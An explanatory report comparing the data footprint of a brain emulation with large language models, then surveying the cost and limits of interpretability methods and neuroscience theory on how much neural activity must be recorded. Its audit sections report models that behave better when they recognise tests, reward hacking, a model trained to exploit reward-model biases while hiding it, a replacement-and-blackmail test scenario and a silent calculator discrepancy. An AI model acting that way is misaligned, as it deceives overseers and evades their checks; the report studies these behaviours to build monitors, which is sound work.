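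The estimates for the brain's fixed structure use 100 bits for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The low estimate for the running state is based on a simple model that stores only a few totals per neuron, and the high estimate on a detailed model with learning. Activity is stored as a list of spikes at eight bytes each, with average firing rates of 0.1 to 5 spikes per second. Lifetime figures cover 80 years.

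For the model's running state, the high figure is for a million-token text and the low one for a text that has only just begun. Its activity per second is one list per layer, or all the values in the previous table. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so saving one list per layer for the whole run would have taken

33 × 10^12 × 0.87 MB = 29 EB.

Saving all four lists per layer, the inner values of the experts, and the queries and outputs of the attention heads would take about 22 MB per token, or 730 EB for the run.

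### Fixed structure

The most dependable result in the table is that the brain has more fixed structure than the models, though how much more depends on what one counts. The brain has 61 synapses for every parameter in K3. The ratio in bytes is much higher because most of the 100 bits per synapse are addresses, which parameters don't need. Synaptic strengths alone, at the precision measured in rats, take up 100 TB, which is 71 times the 1.4 TB of K3's four-bit parameters.

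Describing a synapse's response to recent spikes also takes several constants, so one synapse is not equivalent to one parameter. If each constant counted as a parameter, the ratio would be several hundred.

Counting how often the connections are used gives a lower ratio. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so at 77 tokens per second it uses 8 trillion per second. If neurons fire once per second, spikes reach 170 trillion synapses per second, 21 times as many. Across the range of firing rates, the ratio is between 2 and 106.

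Closed models could be larger than K3. If one had ten times as many parameters as K3, the brain would still have six times as many synapses as the model had parameters, or 3.6 times as many using the lowest estimate of 100 trillion synapses. The brain's wiring diagram would take up 150 times as much space as the model's four-bit parameters. For a language model to have as many parameters as a brain has synapses, open models would have to grow at their recent pace for another few years, or a closed model would have to be much larger than any disclosed so far.

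### Running state

An emulation would have a larger running state than any of these models, but the factor of 80,000 is not very meaningful because it depends heavily on which models are compared. Using the simple brain model instead of the detailed one reduces the emulation's state by a factor of about 1,200. Using Llama 3.1 70B instead of K3 increases the language model's state thirteenfold, although Llama has a fortieth as many parameters. With both changes, the ratio falls to about 5.

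The ratio could also rise again if brain emulations need detailed synapse chemistry, which might take 20 PB, or if developers shrink the cache further. DeepSeek's 5 GB cache would already raise it to 400,000 with the detailed brain model. Parameter and synapse counts are not enough to determine the ratio, because the size of the cache and the state of the synapses both depend on design choices.

### Activity, speed and copies

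The comparison of activity per second depends on how fast the model runs, which is not fixed. Moonshot sells a version of K3.1 Pro that is two to three times as fast. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that this smaller model, running on a single server, produced 89 tokens per second when handling one request. With 64 requests at once, it produced 1,327 tokens per second in total, or about 21 per request. The same server processed prompts at 7,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, because a model can process many prompt tokens simultaneously but must write its answer one token at a time. At 7,000 tokens per second, V4-Flash produces 2.5 GB of activations per second, counting one list per layer.

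Operators could also run an emulation faster or slower than a living brain. Measuring the model in tokens and the brain in seconds of simulated time keeps the comparison independent of both speeds. One second of the brain's spikes takes up as much space as the activations from 516,000 tokens of K3, about half the longest text K3 can handle. That token count depends on the firing rate and on which activations one saves, but not on the hardware. K3.1 Pro would need nearly two hours to write that many tokens at its measured speed.

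The spike list can also be compressed by leaving out neurons that don't fire, which isn't possible for most activations. Only about 1.3% of the brain's neurons would fire in the 13 milliseconds that K3.1 Pro takes to produce a token. A layer of a language model computes a full list of numbers for every token, and few of them are exactly zero. If one instead saved a two-byte value for every neuron each time the model produced a token, the brain would have 129,000 times as much activity data as K3, the ratio of 86 billion neurons to 93 × 7,168 numbers. Sparse firing lowers this to 6,700. Including the model's inner values, while still saving a value for every neuron, gives 8,300.

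Under all the assumptions in the table, an emulated brain produces more data than a single copy of a language model writing text. But companies run many copies of their models at once. About 6,700 copies of K3 would match the brain's spike list, counting one list of activations per layer. 刘 reports that OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, handled 164 trillion tokens in one week of October 2026, or 271 million tokens per second. Their activations would come to 96 TB/s if all the models were the size of V4-Flash, and 362 TB/s if all were the size of K3. An emulated brain whose neurons fired once per second would produce 0.69 TB/s, so the models on this one service generate perhaps 140 to 530 times as much activity data as one brain would.

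These copies are easier to study than their combined data volume suggests, because all copies of a model have the same parameters. A researcher who works out what one part of K3 does can apply the result to every copy. Copies of an emulated brain would also start out identical, but if their synapses could change through learning, their wiring would gradually diverge.

### A lifetime and a training run

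The last ratio could be above or below one. The brain's lifetime produces 60 times as much data as the training run, but only 15 times as much if one saves all four of the lists that DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes between layers, and about 2.4 times as much if one also saves the inner values. If, in addition, neurons fire only once every ten seconds on average, the training run produces four times as much data as the lifetime.

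A training run is more like a lifetime in one respect, because learning changes both the model and the brain throughout. But most of a popular model's activity happens after training. The 164 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled in one week are five times as many as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. If K3 had processed them all, storing one list per layer for each token would have taken 219 EB, as much space as ten years of a brain's spike list.

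## Measured costs of interpreting language models

Storing a language model's activations takes far fewer resources than interpreting them. Nobody designed the way they encode information, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in the brain, which is similarly hard to decode. Researchers have tried several decoding methods and have published enough to show what resources the methods require and how often they go wrong.

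### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a model as wide as K3, each layer's list of 7,168 activations may have to represent far more than 7,168 concepts. A model could do this by giving each concept its own pattern across the whole list and adding together the patterns for the concepts in the text. Only a few concepts are relevant at once, so the patterns would rarely interfere with each other. Researchers call this superposition. If models do this, examining activations one at a time won't reveal much, and researchers have to recover the patterns first.

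A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to do this. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few of them. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed at OpenAI, the equations are

f = TopK(W_enc (x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec f + b

Here x is the list of activations and b is a learned offset. W_enc is a grid of learned numbers that gives each dictionary entry a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_dec holds each entry's pattern. The network multiplies each pattern by its score and adds the results to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖².

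For example, the list (3.1, 3.9) might have a dictionary with three entries: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the offset is zero and the network scores each entry by taking its dot product with the list, the scores are 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. With k set to 1, the network keeps only the third score. The reconstruction is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), so one entry approximates both numbers with a squared error of about 0.02. If that entry scores highly mainly on texts about cooking, that is some evidence that it stands for cooking.

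A person or another language model has to come up with a label such as "cooking" by reading the texts on which an entry scores highly and guessing what they have in common. In automated checks, a model reads some texts that activate the entry and some that don't, writes an explanation, and is then tested on whether the explanation helps it sort new texts correctly.

### Storing or regenerating activations

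Many concepts are rare, so training the autoencoder takes a lot of text. A concept that comes up once in a million tokens appears only 8,000 times in 8 billion tokens. The autoencoder trains on the language model's activations, so someone must also run the model on the text to produce them.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe what this involved at Google DeepMind. They trained autoencoders on every layer of two open models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, at three places in each layer, and on a few layers of a model with 27 billion. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the list that passes between layers has 3,584 numbers. At four bytes each, 8 billion tokens take

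8 × 10^9 × 3,584 × 4 = 1.15 × 10^14 bytes, or 115 TB,

for one place in one layer. The same text, stored as token numbers of 18 bits each, would take 18 GB.

The whole project saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) of activations and used over 20% as much computing as OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model, GPT-3. It produced more than 2,000 autoencoders, many of which differ only in how many entries they use per token.

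The researchers stored the activations on disk instead of running the models again for each new autoencoder. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Regenerating makes more sense if disk space is short, or if the researchers know exactly which settings they want and will need the activations only once.

Stored activations must also reach the chips quickly, because an autoencoder does little computation on each one. Eight of Google's TPU chips took 45 milliseconds to train a dictionary of 131,000 entries on a batch of 4,096 activations. At that speed, a run of eight billion tokens, or about two million batches, takes about a day and reads more than a gigabyte per second. Lieberum and colleagues had several training jobs share each stream of data so that disk speed would not slow them down.

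None of this takes much computing or money by current standards. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 31 times as much computing as training GPT-3, so a fifth of GPT-3's training compute is under 1% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Storing 22.5 PB costs $225,000 at $10 per terabyte. But the models studied were small, and the autoencoders only partly explained them.

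### The price of a smaller error

OpenAI's largest autoencoder had 16 million entries. The team trained it on 40 billion tokens, at a single layer of GPT-4. They also trained many smaller ones to see how the error falls as the budget grows. They measured error as a fraction of what one would get by always guessing the average activation. For the best error reachable with an amount of computing C, the fitted curve is

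error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Only the second term shrinks as C grows. To halve it, C must rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.084), or about 3,800.

A more detailed fit by Gao and colleagues separates the size of the dictionary, n, from the number of entries in use per token, k. In that fit, the part of the error that a larger dictionary can remove is proportional to

n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k)

With 32 entries in use per token, the exponent is −0.163, and halving this part of the error takes a dictionary with 71 times as many entries. Larger dictionaries also need more training text, roughly in proportion to n^0.65, so the computing grows by a factor of about 1,100. With 128 entries in use, it grows by a factor of only about 180. But someone then has to interpret 128 concepts for every token, and the team found that simple explanations of the entries fit less well as more of them are in use.

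Even these factors may be too low. Gao and colleagues point out that the amount of text can't keep growing more slowly than the dictionary, because eventually there would be almost no examples to train each entry on.

Neither fit falls to zero error. The detailed fit leaves an error of about 0.2 with 32 entries in use, however large the dictionary, and the simpler one levels off at 0.09. These floors differ too much for either value to be reliable on its own, but adding a floor substantially improved both types of fit. The team suggests that some of the activations may be noise, or may have a structure that adding up patterns can't capture.

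With k fixed, a larger language model needed a larger dictionary to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

### Explaining all the layers together

One layer is a small part of a model, and a concept can be spread over several layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covered every layer of five newer models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement in December 2025, the project stored about 110 PB of data, equal to nearly two days of the reference brain's spike list. It trained more than a trillion parameters, over 20 times as many as the five models contain combined.

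Dictionaries account for this imbalance. The largest model passes lists of 5,376 numbers between its layers, and the widest autoencoders have about a million entries. Each needs two grids:

2 × 1,048,576 × 5,376 = 11 billion parameters.

That is 40% of the size of the model, to explain one place in one of its layers.

Even a perfect dictionary for every layer would not show how an entry in layer 3 leads to another in layer 20. To trace these links, the team used cross-layer transcoders, which learn to reproduce what the layers compute as well as what they contain. Each entry reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one, so the transcoder needs a separate grid for each pair of layers. Counting each layer paired with itself, ten layers make 55 pairs, and the 93 layers of Kimi K3 would make 4,371.

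The number of parameters therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the amount of computation in a straightforward implementation. McDougall and colleagues used software that skips entries with a score of zero, so computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of parameters still grew with the square, and they had to split the parameters across many chips. They trained transcoders across all layers only for the two smallest models. For the other three, each multi-layer network covers four layers.

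### What a larger budget doesn't fix

More money would help with all of this, but it would not settle whether the dictionary contains the right concepts. Wider autoencoders find concepts that narrower ones miss entirely, and they split broad concepts into finer ones. A small dictionary might have one entry for "dogs" where a larger one has several for different breeds. Nobody knows how to tell when a dictionary is complete, or whether the missing entries matter. McDougall and colleagues list measuring how much a dictionary misses as an open problem, and write that there is still no consensus on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

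Two correct measures of OpenAI's largest autoencoder give very different results. The first is how much of GPT-4's performance survives when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the real activations, compared with deleting the activations altogether. The autoencoder scores 98.2% on this measure, but deleting the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much computing it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstructions. That amount is 10% of the computing used to train GPT-4.

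Explanations of single entries can also mislead. One earlier study found a unit that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A scoring method rated the explanation "stop" highly because the unit responded to some uses of the word, and it gave little weight to the many uses that produced no response. Checking for such false alarms with GPT-4 took too much computing for the OpenAI team to do widely, which made this weakness in the method harder to see.

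The most damaging results came from trying to use the dictionaries. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that classifiers built on dictionary entries generally handled unfamiliar data no better than ordinary ones, although the company's researchers had expected an improvement. Attempts to use the dictionaries to remove knowledge from a model also went poorly. Autoencoders did better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs of whether a model knows facts about a particular person.

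### Probes and lenses

If researchers already know what they are looking for, they can use a probe, which is usually just a weighted sum:

score = w · x + b

To train a probe, researchers collect activations from cases where a property is present and cases where it is absent, then choose the weights w and the offset b that best separate the two groups. Applying the trained probe to a list of 7,168 numbers takes 7,168 multiplications per token. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn a high score instead of doing the task. These probes require little enough computation to run while the model works.

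Researchers can also add or subtract such a direction to change how a model behaves. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in its existing alignment tests, but this meant little because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers partly suppressed this recognition by taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracting it from the activations during the tests. Misbehaviour then rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind points out that autoencoders, despite the work put into them, did no better than this one pair of prompts.

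A probe only gives researchers information about properties they have thought to test for. Lenses are more open-ended. The oldest, the logit lens, feeds the activations from a middle layer straight into the model's last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If "rabbit" scores highly halfway through, the model may later output that word. But the logit lens skips the remaining layers, which would have changed the scores.

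A Jacobian is a grid of derivatives. It records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. A Jacobian lens uses one, J, to approximate the effect of the skipped layers:

token scores ≈ W_out (J x)

where W_out is the grid used in the model's last step. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, added a Jacobian lens in July 2026 and a better version in October. For a model as wide as K3, J has 51 million numbers per layer. Computing it exactly for one token takes thousands of backward passes through the model, but once researchers have an average over many texts they can reuse it. Most of the running cost is then in scoring the 160,000 tokens of the vocabulary.

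The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and a list of tokens poorly expresses a thought such as "the user seems to be testing me".

### Turning activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives a list of activations h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one where h came from. It reads z and tries to work out h. Training reduces the average value of

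‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's answer. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This objective does not require the descriptions to make sense to people, and in some early experiments they degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The team therefore starts by training both copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model, and adds a penalty for drifting too far. To test for hidden codes, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the plain meaning of the words.

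The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's error to the error from always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the autoencoder gives 3, the fraction is 0.7. Training on summaries typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

For an open model with 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. That is 576 chip-hours, or about $1,150 at $2 per chip-hour, for a single layer and not counting the first stage. Training at the scale of the largest models would cost far more, and the team warns that it may be prohibitive.

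Running the autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens to describe the activations at one token. The table shows the compute each method would need to run at one layer of K3, excluding training. K3 itself does roughly 104 billion multiplications per token.

| Method | Multiplications per token | Compared with running K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 7,168 | Less than a ten-millionth |
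| Jacobian lens | 1.2 billion | 1% |
| Sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries | 115 billion | 110% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 52 trillion | 500 times |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to describe every token while a large model is in training, and they find it impractical even for a single transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Describing one layer's activations for all 33 trillion of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training tokens would take 1.65 × 10^16 tokens of text, about as many as OpenRouter would handle in two years at its October 2026 rate.

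### What the descriptions found in audits

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and suggested that the model had inferred from very little evidence that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

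In another test, the researchers asked the model for a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had computed the answer before using the calculator. Attribution graphs, a separate method that traces which dictionary entries influenced an output, supported this.

Descriptions can also reveal a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned it. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work, and both flagged conversations were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 sets of test transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic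 lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged.

The most demanding trial used a model whose training included invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to find the root cause of its behavior. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had an entry for the model's habit of putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected this habit to the others.

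Neither type of autoencoder's own training included the invented documents, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained some information about them. The dictionary had to learn every concept from scratch, using ordinary text that contained nothing about the invented one. A bigger dictionary trained on the same text would probably not have helped.

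### When the descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often include false statements about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. The descriptions were more often right about broad themes than about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more of the same training may not reduce it.

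Reading the text isn't enough to check a claim such as "the model suspects a trick". The verbalizer, which writes these descriptions, is a capable language model and might infer something plausible that was never in the activations. Researchers can test a description by editing it, turning both versions back into activations, and adding the difference to the model's activations. In one test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-written couplet and changed the words around it to match. The model then often ended the couplet on "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled.

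Descriptions also miss things. In one test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6's written answers mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of an answer several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it, and the researchers don't fully understand why. The choice of layer also matters. In the model with the planted secret, an autoencoder trained just before the middle layer picked up the idea of reward-model bias, but one trained two-thirds of the way through did not.

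More chips would pay for more tokens and more layers. They would not show which of two plausible descriptions is true.

### The laboratories' changes of aim

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models, in favour of problems where it could measure whether its work helped. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, comparing them by how well they reconstructed activations with few nonzero entries. The team wrote that, in hindsight, it learned little from this because nobody could say how small the error needed to be.

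The obstacles that Google DeepMind lists are mostly about method. The error of dictionaries "shows no signs of going away". If a researcher disables one part of a model to see what it does, other parts may take over and make the result misleading. For agents that use tools over many steps, explaining one token doesn't explain a long chain of decisions. The team still regards complete reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and does not ask others to stop pursuing it.

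Anthropic followed a year later. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of models fully, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it, though not to rely on them as the main defence. Quick results are also more urgent because newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. When a model does something harmful, investigators want to know what it was "thinking" at the time and can't wait for a full theory.

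These decisions are evidence about the teams' priorities as much as about feasibility. A team that expects very capable AI within a few years might drop a promising ten-year project. But both teams had money, chips and full access to their own models, and neither cites a lack of storage as the reason for the change.

### The case for complete explanation

Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons for a bad reason. A neuron here is one of the inner values that a layer computes, such as those inside K3's experts. Early studies of an image model called InceptionV1 found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, most famously cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation became superposition, which researchers usually addressed by training dictionaries. Cammarata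 attributes most of these mixed responses to flaws in the model's design and to weak tools. With later improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. The essay concludes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters without first training a dictionary.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), finds that neurons in language models are sparse, and that short descriptions fit them and help predict when they will fire. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) highlights the result that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The same post points out that nobody outside the laboratories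 can check whether this holds for closed models, because their designs are secret.

If Goodfire is right, a first pass would take a modest amount of computing. K3 has about 254 million neurons in its experts. If AI agents used a million tokens on experiments with each neuron, the total would be 254 trillion, about eleven days of OpenRouter's traffic. The million tokens per neuron is a guess, but a large company could afford even ten times as much.

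Describing every neuron would still not explain the model, because neurons act together and K3 has 3 × 10^16 pairs of them. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and it is too recent for others to have tested it much. The reason for pursuing it is that probes and audits mostly catch problems that someone suspects or that have already appeared in a transcript. The original hope for reverse-engineering, which testingthewaters quotes from a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, was to anticipate the safety problems of models not yet built.

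## How much activity must be examined: theory and large recordings

Neurons' activity often partly duplicates that of other neurons. If there is enough of this redundancy, an inspector could learn most of what matters from a small fraction of an emulation's activity stream. Neuroscientists already rely on it when they draw conclusions about circuits of millions of neurons from recordings of a few hundred.

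### Counting independent patterns

The dimensionality of a group of neurons is the number of independent patterns needed to describe their activity. A pair of neurons that always fire at the same rate has one dimension, because one number describes both, while a pair that vary independently has two. For larger groups, researchers usually estimate dimensionality with principal component analysis, which finds the pattern across neurons that accounts for the most variance in the activity, then the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

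The number of patterns is often small. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, surveyed 20 experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects. The recordings covered between 20 and 993 neurons, and in every case 12 patterns or fewer captured much of the variance. (Peiran Gao, the first author, is not the Gao who led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders.)

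Weak patterns rarely have a variance of exactly zero, so researchers need a rule for how much they count. A common one is the participation ratio:

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of one pattern. Three equally strong patterns give a D of 3, and if one pattern has all the variance, D is 1. The ratio hides some differences. In an example from Wang, Mai and colleagues, in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, variances of 7, 7 and 1 give the same D of 2.27 as variances of 9, 3 and 3, although the first set describes a pancake and the second a cigar.

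Another approach is to count every pattern that stands out from noise, however weak. The two approaches can give very different results for the same brain.

### Why the task might matter more than the size of the brain

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, argued that the number of neurons researchers must record depends on the complexity of the animal's task and hardly at all on its brain size. The 2017 paper develops the theory and tests it on data from two monkeys reaching for targets in eight directions.

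A reach took 600 milliseconds on average. In one monkey, the activity of the motor areas needed about 126 milliseconds to change appreciably, so it had time for only a few distinct patterns during a reach. Similarly, reaches in nearly the same direction produced nearly the same activity, and the direction had to change by about 1.82 radians (104 degrees) for the pattern to differ much. The theory combines these limits into a single number, the neural task complexity:

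NTC = (2/π)^(K/2) × (L₁/ℓ₁) × (L₂/ℓ₂) × … × (L_K/ℓ_K)

K is the number of quantities that vary in the task, here time and direction. L is the range of each, and ℓ is how far it must change before the activity looks different. For this monkey,

NTC = (2/π) × (600/126) × (2π/1.82) ≈ 10.5.

Gao and colleagues prove that the dimensionality of recorded activity (D) can't exceed the neuronal task complexity (NTC) or the number of recorded neurons, whichever is smaller. In one monkey, D was 7.1 and the NTC was 10.5, with 109 neurons recorded. In the other, D was 4.6 and the NTC was 8.6, with 42 neurons. D hardly changed when the researchers discarded up to two thirds of the neurons and looked at single slices of the task. If the other neurons behave like the recorded ones, even a recording of all of the roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex would stay below 10.5 dimensions for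 this task.

Getting the right number of dimensions doesn't guarantee the right picture of the activity. For that, the distances between activity patterns should also come out right. The number of neurons, M, that is enough for this is roughly

M = (K/ε²) × (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃)

where ε is the largest acceptable fractional error in any distance, N is the number of neurons in the circuit, and the c's are constants. N appears only inside a logarithm. Going from the 500 million neurons of macaque motor cortex to the 86 billion of a human brain multiplies N by 172 but raises log N by only a quarter. For a harder task, reaching to any point on a sphere, Gao and colleagues predict at most 25 dimensions and estimate that about 300 neurons would keep the error within 20%.

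These results depend on several assumptions:

- The theory describes activity averaged over many repetitions of the same action. Averaging removes whatever differs from one repetition to the next, including any thoughts unrelated to the task.
- The neurons nobody recorded must be statistically similar to the recorded ones. This is plausible within one well-mixed region, but several regions would need separate analyses.
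- The formula for M also requires each activity pattern to be spread over many neurons. If a pattern depends mostly on one neuron, any sample without that neuron gives a badly distorted picture.

Gao and colleagues checked the last assumption by taking small samples from the neurons they had, and found that it held well. But they had to treat 109 neurons as the entire circuit, so they couldn't detect anything missing from those 109.

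An emulated person's ordinary day also involves more than two or three task parameters. In the estimate for reaching to a sphere, each angle multiplies the NTC by about 2.7, so ten such parameters would allow nearly 20,000 dimensions. The number of neurons to record grows more slowly, roughly with the square of the number of parameters. However, nobody knows how to list the parameters of an everyday activity such as a conversation.

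For activity that never repeats, Gao and Ganguli give a different rule. Suppose the activity has D dimensions, and researchers record M neurons in P situations with a signal-to-noise ratio S. It is then roughly sufficient that M and P are both larger than D and that

S × √(M × P) > D

With 20 dimensions (D) and a poor signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, the number of recorded neurons (M) times the number of situations (P) must exceed 40,000. Recording a little over 200 neurons in 200 situations would be enough, as would recording 100 neurons in a little over 400. The total number of neurons in the circuit again doesn't matter, though D might be very large for a whole brain.

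### Random mixtures of all the neurons

The formula for M comes from the mathematics of random projection, a method of recording random mixtures of all the neurons' activity instead of the activity of a sample of neurons. To make a mixture, a program randomly gives each neuron a plus or minus sign and adds up the signed activity.

Suppose two activity patterns are identical except that one neuron's value is higher by 2 and another's is lower by 2. The squared distance between the patterns is 2² + 2² = 8. If the two neurons have the same sign in a mixture, the differences cancel and the mixture doesn't change. If they have opposite signs, the mixture changes by 4, a squared change of 16. Both cases are equally likely, so the average squared change is 8, which equals the squared distance. A single mixture gives a poor estimate, but the average over thousands of mixtures is close.

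The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard mathematical result, gives a number of mixtures that is enough for n patterns if the squared distance between every pair may be off by at most a fraction ε:

number of mixtures = 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For a million patterns and a 10% error in squared distances, the formula gives about 12,000 mixtures (4 × 13.8 / 0.00467). The distances themselves are then within about 5% of their true values. The lemma guarantees only that some set of 12,000 mixtures works, but a randomly chosen set of 14,000 works at least 99% of the time.

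The number of neurons doesn't appear in this formula, and the number of patterns matters little. At one pattern every 10 milliseconds, a million patterns cover less than three hours. Covering a year would take about 19,000 mixtures.

Each spike adds 1 to, or subtracts 1 from, every one of the 12,000 running totals. At one spike per neuron per second, that requires

86 × 10^9 × 12,000 ≈ 10^15 additions per second,

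or about 0.3% of the arithmetic in an event-driven emulation. Each chip could keep totals for its own neurons, and the chips would combine them every 10 milliseconds. Storing all the plus and minus signs would take 129 TB, but a program can regenerate them from a short seed. The mixtures themselves would take up 4.8 MB/s at four bytes each, about 140,000 times less than the spike list.

Neuroscientists can't do this with electrodes, which pick up only the neurons next to them. The software running an emulation already processes every spike, so it can easily add each one to some totals. The lemma also holds for any set of patterns, even patterns that depend on very few neurons, so the assumption that activity is spread out is no longer needed.

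An inspector could use the mixtures to find moments when the brain was in similar states, group those states, and notice when a new one appeared. But the mixtures don't show what a state means or which neurons are responsible for it.

### Larger recordings

If a few hundred neurons are enough, recording more should eventually stop revealing new patterns. Early recordings were too small to test this well. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (*Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, 2016) found that dimensionality in the sensory cortex of alert rats grew in proportion to the number of neurons, and grew faster between trials than when the rats were responding to a stimulus. Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (*Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, 2016) found that tens of neurons and hundreds of trials were enough to identify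 the dominant shared patterns.

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of awake mice viewing 2,800 natural images. They showed the images twice and kept only the activity that repeated, to separate real responses from noise. The variance of the nth strongest pattern of activity was proportional to 1/n. With 1,000 patterns, the first ten would hold 39% of the variance, the next 90 would hold 30%, and the last 900 would hold 31%, so there is no obvious point after which the remaining patterns can be ignored. The 1/n rule also held after the team altered the images to remove their statistical regularities, so those regularities alone do not explain it.

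*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, a reanalysis of the same data, partly supports the idea that the task sets the dimensionality. It finds about 150 dimensions for the full set of images but only about 15 for a random subset of 32. The exact shape of the curve is less certain. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* points out that the shape is hard to estimate from noisy data with more neurons than trials, and Wang and colleagues note that the strong and weak patterns may not follow a single rule.

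Similar but much coarser evidence comes from people. *Universal scale-free representations* (2024) used brain scans of people viewing thousands of natural images. The results fit a power law, the same general kind of rule as 1/n, over a nearly 10,000-fold range in the number of dimensions. But brain scans can't show how much more detail single neurons would add.

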